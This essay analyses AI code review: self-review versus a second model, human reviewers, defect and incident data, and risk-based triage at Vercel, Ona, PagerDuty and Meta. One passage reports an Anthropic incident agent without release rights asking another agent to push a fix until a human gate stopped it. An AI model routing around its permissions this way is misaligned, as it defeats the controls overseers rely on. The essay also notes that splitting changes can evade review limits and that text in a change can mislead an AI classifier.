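Most AI review of agent-written code on GitHub comes from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, published in August 2026, identified 248,641 agent-written changes with at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, or 84%. A different product reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that were also reviewed by the product that wrote them.

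GitHub's Copilot accounts for 166,442 of the 208,145. Other authors had very different reviewers. Claude Code, for example, reviewed only ten of the 2,052 reviewed changes that it wrote.

A single product may use one model to write a change and another to review it. GitHub's *Pick a model for @copilot in pull request comments* (2026) describes how developers can choose the model that writes a Copilot change, while GitHub's documentation says that Copilot's reviewer uses a mix of models that customers can't switch. Products from different companies may also use the same model. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how often a model reviews its own work, and because the dataset doesn't record which changes contained defects, it can't show whether such reviews miss more defects.

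### What a different model adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring relied partly on Korean keywords, which may also have favoured GPT-5.4 because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

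Claude and GPT-5.4 were not independent either. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with the 54 expected from their separate scores if they had been independent. This is a correlation (*r*) of about 0.3.

A reviewer's strength can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions as well as their own. The reviewer, which could not run any code, received the problem and the proposed program and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

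| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, and Claude fixed 26 of them. Claude had ten wrong programs, and each model fixed three of them. Using a different model was therefore somewhat better than self-review for GPT-5.5's mistakes, but no better for Claude's. GPT-5.5 also broke some of Claude's working programs by rewriting them. An AI reviewer that only comments can't break code directly, but the agent that wrote the code may follow its bad advice.

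The experiments by Song and by Xiang and colleagues used artificial tasks. paddo kept a log of real tasks in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed changes after Claude. The log contains 51 such reviews between September 20 and October 27, 2026. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. For example, Codex and Grok each noticed that a refund could count twice after a payment service timed out.

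The 29 reviews covered far fewer than 29 changes. They found 44 serious bugs in about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews concerned one large pull request. paddo also warns that Claude had reviewed at only medium effort, that some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and that a small model extracted the counts, which paddo only spot-checked. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

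The log doesn't include a second Claude review for comparison, so Claude might have found some of these bugs by reviewing the code again. Still, the refund bug and others like it are serious enough that a second model seems worth trying. GitHub has added a model from a different family to its command-line coding agent to check the agent's plans and code.

The benefit of mixing models may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or if they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors. Both studies predate current models, and it is unclear how well their results apply to code review.

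### Fresh sessions and tests

A company may be able to make its checks more independent without a second model. It can have the same model review the code in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code, since the reasoning in that conversation may lead the model to accept a mistake. It can also run tests. Anthropic does both when it reviews the code of Claude Code.

The evidence that AI reviews its own work better in a fresh session is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that Claude found 27% of the planted errors in a fresh session and 28% in the session where it had written the material. A second review in the original session found only 23% and raised more false alarms. A fresh session was therefore clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. In a more encouraging example from Xiang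 and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own wrong programs when it saw only the problem and the code.

Tests can add more independence because their results come from running the program rather than from a model's opinion of it. They add less if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, since both may contain the same misunderstanding.

Tests can also miss rare faults. All 48 programs in the missile-launch experiment had passed 200 random tests before Ron and colleagues ran them on a million inputs, and 21 then failed at least once. A fault that affects 400 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests. Random orders at the shop would rarely come to exactly 50 euros, so someone has to think of testing that amount.

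### How independent a human reviewer is

A person doesn't share a language model's particular blind spots, but can misread a specification just as an AI can. In the 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities worked without contacting each other, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Some of the shared mistakes also involved geometry.

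A person's knowledge of the project matters more. For example, a colleague who has heard that free delivery is ending can spot a change that no longer makes sense, while one who hasn't may know no more than the AI. People are also less independent if they instructed the agent or read the AI's comments before the code.

Human reviewers can add at least as much to an AI's review as a second AI would, even if they find fewer defects on their own, when their misses are independent of the first AI's. The human reviewers in the earlier example found 24% of all defects. If their misses were independent of those of an AI that finds 33%, the two would find 49% together. Replacing the people with a second AI that also finds 33% would give 48% if *r* were 0.3, and 42% if it were 0.6.

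Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between human and AI misses directly. The rough comparison of the two benchmarks suggested that AI finds about a third of defects whether or not people find them. If that is right, human and AI misses are roughly independent. A company could check this by having people and AI review the same changes and counting how many known defects both miss.

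## Defects and vulnerabilities that get through

Any set of reviewers misses some defects, and those that the tests also miss reach users. Many people conclude that a person should read AI-written code because it is buggy and companies that rely on it have outages. That reasoning combines three claims:

1. AI-written code has more defects than code written by people.
2. More defects reach users when AI writes the code.
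3. Human review would have stopped them.

Only the third claim bears directly on whether AI can replace human reviewers. The first two could be true even if reviewers catch almost nothing, and the third could be true even if AI writes better code than people do.

The number of defects that get through is *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of changes, *d* is the average number of defects per change, and *c* is the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a team starts with 50 changes a week and an average of one defect per ten changes. As in the earlier example, its AI reviewer finds 33% of defects and its human reviewers find 24%, so together they find 49% if their misses are independent.

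| | Changes per week | Defects per change | Share caught | Defects that get through per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 0.10 | 49% | 2.6 |
| Agents add more changes | 80 | 0.10 | 49% | 4.1 |
| The code also gets worse | 80 | 0.17 | 49% | 6.9 |
| The team also drops human review | 80 | 0.17 | 33% | 9.1 |

Dropping human review accounts for about a third of the increase from 2.6 to 9.1. A company can't tell from its incident count alone which of the three causes is responsible.

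### Whether AI writes worse code

The most quoted figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells AI review. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that the company examined 470 open-source pull requests in December 2025, 320 written with AI and 150 by people alone, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI. Logic and correctness problems were about 75% more common in the AI group, security problems 1.5 to 2 times as common, and readability problems more than three times as common.

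An issue can be a badly named variable, so not every issue is a defect. The figure is also per change, so AI-assisted changes could have more issues simply because they are larger. Developers also choose when to use AI, and may use it for different kinds of work than they do without it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied 807 GitHub projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Adoption raised the code's cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by roughly 41%, and warnings from code scanners rose by about 30%, according to *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026). The extra complexity remained even as teams got used to the tool. Neither measure counts defects, but complex code is harder to review and repair.

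Results also depend on the model. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 initially got about three times as many programming problems wrong as Claude Opus 4.7. A single multiplier for "AI-written code" is therefore a poor estimate for any particular agent, and CodeRabbit's is also a year old.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), a more demanding test of current models, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. So even a leading model often writes changes that fall short of a maintainer's standard.

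A maintainer can reject working code because it is hard to follow or doesn't fit the project, so the score doesn't mean that half of the agent's changes contain bugs. There is also no human score to compare it with, and benchmark tasks may be harder than everyday work. The score is a good reason to check an agent's changes before they merge, but another AI could do the checking.

The evidence on security is thinner. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that fewer vulnerabilities now reach the final stage before release, but that those that do are among the hardest to find. Clinton gives no numbers for this. If the claim is right, a company can have AI write most of its code and still let fewer vulnerabilities through, provided its checks improve faster than its output grows.

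### Whether more defects reach users

The largest dataset on this comes from Faros, which sells software for tracking how engineering teams use AI. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives newer figures from the most recent 12 months of data.

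| Increase with AI adoption | Data to March 2026 | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Production incidents per merged change | 242.7% | 14.5% |
| Production incidents per month | 57.9% | 125.4% |
| Bugs per change | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Average size of a change | 51.3% | 71.8% |
| Changes merged without review by a person or an AI | 31.3% | 76.3% |

Comparing each team with itself removes the effects of differences between teams that stay the same over time, such as what each team builds, but not the effects of other changes. AI adoption grew during those two years, so the high-adoption quarters are mostly the later ones. If a company also gained customers, laid off engineers or began to record incidents more carefully, the effects of those changes would look like effects of AI.

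Faros doesn't report a comparison group like the one that He and colleagues used. It also lists only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers don't see the others.

The 242.7% increase would take a team from two incidents per 100 merged changes to about seven. The original report says that the probability of an incident more than tripled, but Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects this, explaining that the figure is a ratio, that one change can be linked to several incidents, and that not every incident comes from the latest merge.

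Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per change rose by 242.7%, which would mean that the number of merged changes fell by more than half. But it also reports that developers merged 16.2% more changes each. Probably either the two incident figures cover different teams, or teams that started with very few incidents have a large effect on the average.

The newer figures are easier to reconcile. Together they imply that merged changes nearly doubled, which would explain most of the 125.4% rise in monthly incidents. Each change was only slightly more likely than before to be followed by an incident, but users still experience more than twice as many failures.

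Changes also got bigger. If bugs per change rose by 43.9% and the average change grew by 71.8%, there were about 16% fewer bugs per changed line. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Faros says it still has to examine how much of the deterioration comes from the larger changes. But the calculation is a reason to doubt that these data show AI writes worse code.

The data also don't show what happens when agents work alone. In the first dataset, AI agents opened less than 1% of pull requests without a person prompting them. The figures mostly describe developers who used AI to write code and then submitted it themselves.

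Faros doesn't say what share of changes merged without review before the increase, so a 31.3% rise could take the share from 2% to 2.6% or from 40% to 53%. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in public projects in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. Some of those authors were probably people who had read the agent's code themselves.

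According to Faros, the software-monitoring company New Relic surveyed 200 technology leaders about AI-written code. In the survey, 78% said production incidents had increased, and 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the point of review. Both could be true, because a team that merges twice as many slightly better changes can still have more incidents.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. We can infer little from this about whether AI makes outages more common, because once AI writes most of a company's code, it will probably have written the code behind most of the company's outages, even if that code is better than what people wrote before.

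At least one company, the customer-service software maker Intercom, reports the opposite trend. It automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, Clinton writes. Its deployments doubled while downtime caused by breaking changes fell by 35%, so this downtime fell by about two-thirds per deployment. Intercom may have improved its tests at the same time, and the changes it approves automatically are presumably among its safest. Still, Intercom shows that a company can merge some changes without human approval and have less downtime than before.

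### Whether a person would have stopped them

Incidents and unreviewed changes both increased in the same dataset, but Faros doesn't report how many of the incidents came from unreviewed changes. Faros attributes the incidents to code that was already bad before it reached review. It advises companies to improve what agents know about the codebase instead of adding reviewers. It would still require a person or an AI to review every change, with people reviewing the high-risk ones.

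Faros also ran an AI reviewer on 28 merged changes that people had approved, and it reported critical problems in every one. An AI reviewer can exaggerate how serious a problem is, so this doesn't prove that all 28 were dangerous. But if even a few were, people had approved dangerous changes.

Individual incidents could provide better evidence if companies published who wrote the change, who reviewed it and whether the fault was visible in the code, but they rarely publish all three.

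In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute over the cause. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and only the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to the engineer's mistake and to its own systems, for letting the mistake affect so much of the site. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether anyone reviewed or approved what the engineer did. A colleague might have caught the mistake, unless they also trusted the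 outdated page.

Amazon partly disputes reports that it then tightened its rules. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* uses internal documents to describe a different measure, 90 days of extra "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. Both this report and Amazon's denial could be accurate if the extra checks depended on which system a change affected rather than whether AI had helped write it. Even if Amazon did adopt the stricter rule, that would show only that its managers expected human approval to help.

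The Financial Times linked Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro to a disruption of one cloud service in one region in December 2025. GeekWire quotes Amazon's reply that the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning that someone had set access permissions incorrectly. If that is right, reviewing the tool's code would not have helped much, but a colleague who checked the permissions might have noticed the mistake.

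In the Microsoft 365 outage of November 13, 2026, Outlook was down for most of the day and Teams failed for businesses worldwide. According to Microsoft's initial report, as summarised in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a fix released in July for the servers that handle incoming traffic contained a bug that made them lock up under a particular kind of load.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff concludes that people wrote, reviewed and tested the software in the traditional way. That is plausible, although Microsoft could have meant only that no agent triggered the failure. If Woodruff is right, human review failed here. Holkeri argues that review was never good at finding faults that depend on load, timing or how components interact, and that most teams rely on automated checks and monitoring to catch them.

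According to Anthropic, both human and automated reviewers let through the Claude Code change that made Claude forgetful. More context and a better AI reviewer would have helped more than approval from another person with the same information.

Clinton describes a case in which human review did stop an agent. The agent investigates production incidents at Anthropic but has no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix, and a human review gate stopped the attempt. Clinton doesn't say whether the fix was faulty, so the case is evidence that human approval can prevent agents from exceeding their permissions, not that people find bugs in agents' code. A technical limit on which agents can release code could also have stopped the attempt, and Anthropic concluded that it should limit access and actions instead of relying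 on a model's instructions.

None of these incidents shows an AI-written change that was merged without a person reading it, harmed users, and contained a fault that a reviewer would probably have caught. Such cases may well have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them. But the best-known outages are poor evidence for keeping human review.

A company could test the third claim by randomly assigning similar changes to AI approval alone or to AI review plus careful human review, and counting incidents. Meta's incident rates are relevant, but random assignment would separate the effect of human review from the effect of choosing safer changes for AI approval.

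Such a test needs many changes. If dropping human review raised the share of changes that cause an incident from 2% to 3%, a company would need about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta could do this quickly, but the team with 80 changes a week would need almost two years, and its AI reviewer would be obsolete by then.

### What reverts leave out

Incidents are rare, so researchers often count reverts instead. But a team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Many serious faults do not meet all three conditions.

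The Microsoft bug was live for more than three months before the outage, so a study that counted reverts within 30 days would have recorded the July fix as a success. After that long, other changes may also depend on the faulty one, so engineers often write a new fix instead of reverting it, and the revert count stays at zero despite a major outage.

Other faults develop gradually and don't come from a single change. Suppose an agent working on the online shop's mobile app adds a third copy of the delivery rule. All three copies set the minimum for free delivery at 50 euros, so customers pay the right amount. A year later the shop raises the minimum to 60 euros, and a developer updates only the other two copies. The app now gives free delivery on orders between 50 and 60 euros. The team will probably correct the third copy rather than revert the change that created it. The added complexity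 that the Carnegie Mellon researchers found can also make later mistakes more likely.

A vulnerability can go unnoticed for even longer because the software works normally until someone attacks it. For example, the shop might show each customer's order at a web address that ends in the order number, and an agent might leave out the code that checks who is asking. Customers who follow the link in their confirmation email see the correct order, so they don't notice that anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name and address. The tests may miss the fault too, leaving nobody with a reason to revert the change.

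The flaws AI has recently found in PHP and other widely used software show how long such faults can last. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that IT teams are hurrying to patch flaws AI has uncovered, and that some of the patches have caused outages. A vulnerability merged today may therefore cause an outage years later when a team patches it, even if no one ever exploits it.

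The finding by He and colleagues that reverts didn't become more common is therefore much weaker evidence about hidden faults than about obvious ones. If people stop reading code, they may notice fewer of its problems, so a company could have fewer reverts because its staff know less about its software.

Counts of deleted code don't reliably show how much bad AI-written code got through. Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861% as teams adopted AI. Developers may have been replacing bad AI-written code, or clearing out old code they previously had no time to improve. Faros suggests checking how old the deleted lines were. If most were only a few weeks old, rework is the more likely explanation.

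To find hidden faults before they cause harm, a company could take two random samples of changes some months after they were merged, one of changes that people had read and one of changes that nobody had read. Security specialists and a strong AI reviewer could inspect both, without the specialists being told which was which. The samples should contain similar kinds of changes, since developers are more likely to read the risky ones. The company could then compare how many serious faults remained in each sample, including those that no user or attacker had found.

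## Sorting changes by risk

The aim of risk-based triage is to identify in advance the few changes people should read, such as the 50 in the earlier example that contained half of a team's serious mistakes.

### When a person should review

Human review of a change is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the change is harmful despite passing AI review and the automated checks, and *d* is the probability that a human reviewer would stop it if it is harmful. *L* is the average loss if a harmful change reaches users, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.

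The table applies this rule to two changes at the online shop, using invented numbers. One changes a button's colour. The other rewrites the refund code, where a fault could refund many customers twice.

| Change | *p* | *d* | *L* | Average loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button colour | 0.5% | 50% | $200 | $0.50 | $40 |
| Refund code, fault visible to a careful reader | 2% | 40% | $50,000 | $400 | $100 |
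| Refund code, fault hard to see | 2% | 5% | $50,000 | $50 | $100 |

Reviewing the button colour costs 80 times what it saves. If a careful reader has a fair chance of seeing the fault in the refund code, reviewing that code saves four times what it costs. But if the fault appears only when the payment service is overloaded, and almost nobody would notice it by reading the code, the review costs twice what it saves, even though the change is just as dangerous.

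A high risk alone therefore doesn't justify human review, but the refund code's expected loss of $1,000 still justifies some action. The shop could test the code against an overloaded payment service, release it to 1% of customers first to reduce *L*, or find a reviewer who has seen such faults before and so has a higher *d*.

Real faults can be this hard to see. Buenahora describes how a library upgrade at the software company Tealium halved performance, which engineers discovered only through week-long load tests. Intercom reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that most of its largest outages did not come from changes to product code, so no reviewer of that code could have prevented them. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, experts at Meta examined the incidents linked to changes that the company's automated system had reviewed, and apparently concluded that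 a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

The rule leaves out what people learn by reading code. A company can subtract the value of that learning from *c*, which makes more reviews worthwhile.

### What companies sort by

Nobody knows *p*, *d* and *L* for an individual change, so companies rely on rough substitutes. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a proposal for organising work with agents, sorts changes by how far they reach and how easily a team can undo them. It lets agents make local, reversible changes on their own. If a change adds to an interface that other software uses, the agent may proceed while a person reviews the change. If a change breaks such an interface, a person has to approve it before it merges.

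The incident-response company PagerDuty uses an AI to assign each change to one of ten kinds of work, from documentation to database changes, and to one of five levels of impact, according to its *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026). For each of the 50 combinations, the company tracks how often people approve an agent's changes without asking for revisions. It plans to allow automatic approval only for combinations with enough examples and a high enough approval rate. In July 2026 the system was still only collecting evidence.

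Ona, which sells AI coding tools, uses a checklist of six conditions for AI approval, described in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026). The change must have fewer than 1,000 lines, and it must not affect login and permission logic, database structure, infrastructure, monitoring, or the formats in which services exchange data.

These methods estimate how likely a change is to do harm, how much harm it could do, or a mixture of the two. None of them estimates *d*, so they can send people changes that people are bad at checking.

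### Vercel's two labels

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel, which hosts websites, tried triage on a codebase that contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. The codebase receives more than 400 changes a week, and each one used to need a person's approval. Changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review, although reviewers approved more than half without comment and 18% in under five minutes.

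Vercel's risk classifier is a prompt to Google's Gemini model, which reads the diff, title and description and labels the change high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes affect styling, tests, documentation or the user interface. They also include changes that rewrite code without altering what it does, or that add features that are still switched off.

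The model must first copy lines from the diff as evidence, then explain its reasoning and list what changed, and give the label last. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it gave the label first, it might then invent a justification. Quoting the code first also makes the model less likely to base the label on a misleading title, such as "small cleanup" on a change to login code.

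The model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. This is reasonable for a colour change, but less so when the danger comes from code outside the diff.

Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and a change to certain protected files always needs human review. A person also reviews the change if the model fails or gives an invalid answer. Text in a change can mislead a classifier, so Vercel never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors.

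Phamous and colleagues don't mention a separate search for bugs before a low-risk change is approved. If there is none, a change can be approved because a mistake in it would probably do little damage, without an AI having looked for mistakes. Ona's system is stricter in this respect, because its AI also reviews code quality and can pass a change to a person even if the change meets all six conditions.

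Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every change, but the labels had no effect. The team compared them with its own judgement and spent about three weeks improving the prompt.
2. The classifier posted its label and reasoning on each change, with a link for reporting mistakes. People still had to approve everything.
3. Low-risk changes received automatic approval, while high-risk ones still needed a person. Developers could ask for a human review of any change.

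Before starting, the team agreed to stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if it had to return the live site to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the engineers came to oppose the system. Setting limits in advance makes bad results harder to explain away.

The limit on reverts was very loose, though. The usual revert rate of 1.7% includes risky changes, and the team reverted only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed during the experiment. Reverts of low-risk changes could have become more than ten times as common without ending the experiment.

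### What Vercel found

Phamous and colleagues report that 58% of changes now merge without a human reviewer and that the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. The 58% doesn't quite fit their other figures, because people voluntarily reviewed 43% of the low-risk changes during the experiment. Even if every change had been low-risk, at most 57% could have skipped review. The 58% may come from a later period or include only low-risk changes.

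The team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review. Of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, it reverted two.

Zero reverts in 671 changes doesn't mean that the true revert rate is zero. If the rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no reverts would be (1 − *r*)^671. That is 51% for a rate of 0.1%, but only about 2% for a rate of 0.6%. Vercel gives 0.6% as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For zero reverts in *n* changes, the method it used puts that upper end at

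3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

which is 0.57% when *n* is 671.

This bound helps to estimate *p* for the decision rule. Suppose at most 0.6% of such changes are harmful, a reviewer would stop half of those, and a review costs $40. Human review is then worthwhile only if a harmful change costs more than about $13,000 on average, which is unlikely for styling and documentation. The true *p* may be higher than the revert rate because some faults never lead to a revert, but it would have to be much higher to change this conclusion.

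The comparison between the two groups is much weaker evidence. Developers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have asked for help with the ones they were unsure about. The unreviewed changes would then have been safer to begin with, and might have had even fewer reverts if people had reviewed them. Some teams also reviewed everything out of habit or to share knowledge, and those teams may work on different parts of the site.

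Two reverts are also too few to compare the groups. If reverts had been equally likely in both groups, there would still have been about a 19% chance of both falling in the reviewed group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group. At 400 changes a week, collecting them would take more than half a year even if every change were low-risk.

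Seventy percent of the voluntary reviews produced no comments. Vercel mostly compared unreviewed changes with changes that someone approved without comment, so its results can't show what careful review would have caught.

Intercom's first trial was even smaller, with just over 100 changes and no reverts, which by the same formula is compatible with a revert rate of up to 3.7%. Rewind, a company that backs up business data, has an AI reviewer that qualifies about 40% of changes for approval without a person. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports that in the first two weeks, people who also reviewed the changes it approved agreed with it about 99% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence that the AI reviews well if people approve most changes anyway.

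### Whether people review the risky changes better

Triage is supposed to give reviewers more time for the changes that need human review. At Vercel, reviewers' average load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%.

The last figure comes from what Phamous and colleagues call "stage 2". If they mean the second phase, people still had to approve every change then, so the high-risk label, rather than spare time, probably prompted the concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved as a formality barely moved, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

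One of those high-risk changes, which altered how the site redirects visitors from one address to another, caused the only incident in the experiment that forced Vercel to roll back its site. The classifier correctly marked the change high-risk, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it. The incident shows that a correct label protects users only if the reviewer finds the problem, though a single case can't show how often reviewers miss such faults.

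*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's test of a way to make reviewers more effective. Meta randomly divided 15,794 of its riskiest code changes into two groups. One group went through normal review. In the other, the system added a reviewer who knew the code, and warned the change's author if they tried to land it without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one.

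Reviewers in the second group wrote 9% more long comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The changes took only 0.45% longer from publication to landing. Meta assigned the changes at random, so the new process very probably caused these differences. But reviewers spent only about 1% more time reading, and the study didn't measure incidents, so it doesn't show how much *d* improved.

### When the classifier is wrong

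A classifier that misjudges risk can either waste a human review on a harmless change or let a dangerous one merge without human review. Kamalı and colleagues regard misclassification as potentially the critical drawback of triage, because a high-risk change labelled low-risk can bypass the strict review it needs.

Vercel lets its classifier mark more low-risk changes as high-risk so that it misses fewer high-risk ones. The classifier marks 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, so 8% and 7% would pass as low-risk. It marks only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes as high-risk. The rule on protected files may catch some of the high-risk changes that the classifier misses.

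Whether 80 is too many depends on which other changes are labelled low-risk. Suppose the 80 are as dangerous as the shop's refund code, and careful reviewers would stop 40% of the faults. Reviewing all 80 would cost $8,000 and prevent $32,000 in losses on average. But nobody knows which 80 they are. If they are mixed in with 10,000 styling changes, people would have to review those as well, which would cost $400,000. Improving the classifier or protecting more files would be cheaper.

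This assumes that the 80 are typical security changes. They could be safer if the classifier mostly misses changes that barely affect security, or more dangerous if it misses those whose effects are hard to see. Vercel checked its classifier against its own engineers' assessments of risk, so the 92% doesn't measure the share of truly harmful changes the classifier catches.

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested classifiers on changes that had caused harm. After an incident, engineers at Amazon's Prime Video write a report that names the change responsible. The researchers used these reports to collect 149 harmful changes and added 2,831 others, so that 5% of the sample was harmful, the same share as at Prime Video.

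| Classifier | Harmful changes flagged | Flagged changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 79.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six examples | 77.9% | 15.7% |
| Statistical model trained on past changes | 78.8% | 92.6% |

With six examples, Claude would flag about 740 of the 2,980 changes. The remaining 2,240 would include 33 harmful ones, or 1.5%. That is much lower than 5%, but it may still be too high for a service that broadcasts live football. If an outage during a match cost $1 million and a reviewer had only a 5% chance of preventing it, reviewing an unflagged change would still save $750 on average.

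The statistical model wrongly rated far fewer changes as high-risk, but it missed about as many harmful changes. Its results may overstate its accuracy, since Kurup and colleagues tested it on randomly selected changes instead of training it on older ones and testing it on newer ones. Prime Video had not yet tried it on live decisions. Anthropic has released stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they may do better.

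### Small changes with large effects

The number of lines in a change is easy to count but is a poor measure of risk, as two examples from North show. A twelve-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows can lock the table and take down the whole service. Three thousand lines that a tool regenerated from an updated specification may carry almost no risk.

Kurup and colleagues found the same pattern. A model that used only the amount of code each change added, deleted or modified caught 61% of harmful changes, and 54% of the changes it flagged were harmful. A model that used only the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, caught 78%, and 85% of the changes it flagged were harmful. Removing the size measures from the full model did not worsen its performance.

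Size matters more for *d* and *c*, because people find fewer defects when they read too much at once, and large changes take longer to read. Vercel's rule on changes to 100 or more files therefore gives people the changes they are least able to check. Rewind also has a size limit, of about 10,000 lines, but North explains that it exists because nobody can keep so much code in mind and is unrelated to the risk label. Intercom's AI reviewer refuses large changes and requires the author to break them up.

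### Splitting a change to stay below the limit

Breaking up a large change usually helps because each part is easier to understand, test and undo. Stark reports that Ona's engineers moved toward smaller changes once large ones were more likely to need human review, and sees this as an advantage.

But splitting can also remove human review without making anything safer. At Ona, a change of 1,500 lines would need human review, but the same change split into two of 750 lines might not. An agent can split its work like this in seconds. After Ona introduced AI approval, the number of changes it merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149, probably in part because engineers divided the same work into more pieces.

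Changes that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one change at the shop adds a function that pays refunds but doesn't check whether the customer has already been refunded. Nothing uses the function yet, so the classifier labels the change low-risk. A second change adds a line that connects the function to a button. A reviewer who saw both changes might ask about double refunds, but a classifier that checks only the second could miss the problem, because the line looks ordinary on its own.

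Features that are switched off create the same problem. Vercel treats them as low-risk, which makes sense while they are off. But a one-word change may turn one on, and all the code behind it could have merged without a person reading it. A company with this rule should treat switching the feature on as the risky change and have someone review all the code behind it then.

PagerDuty's design might catch some of these cases, because it classifies both the agent's plan, before any code exists, and the finished change. A company could also group all the changes for one task and give them a single label.

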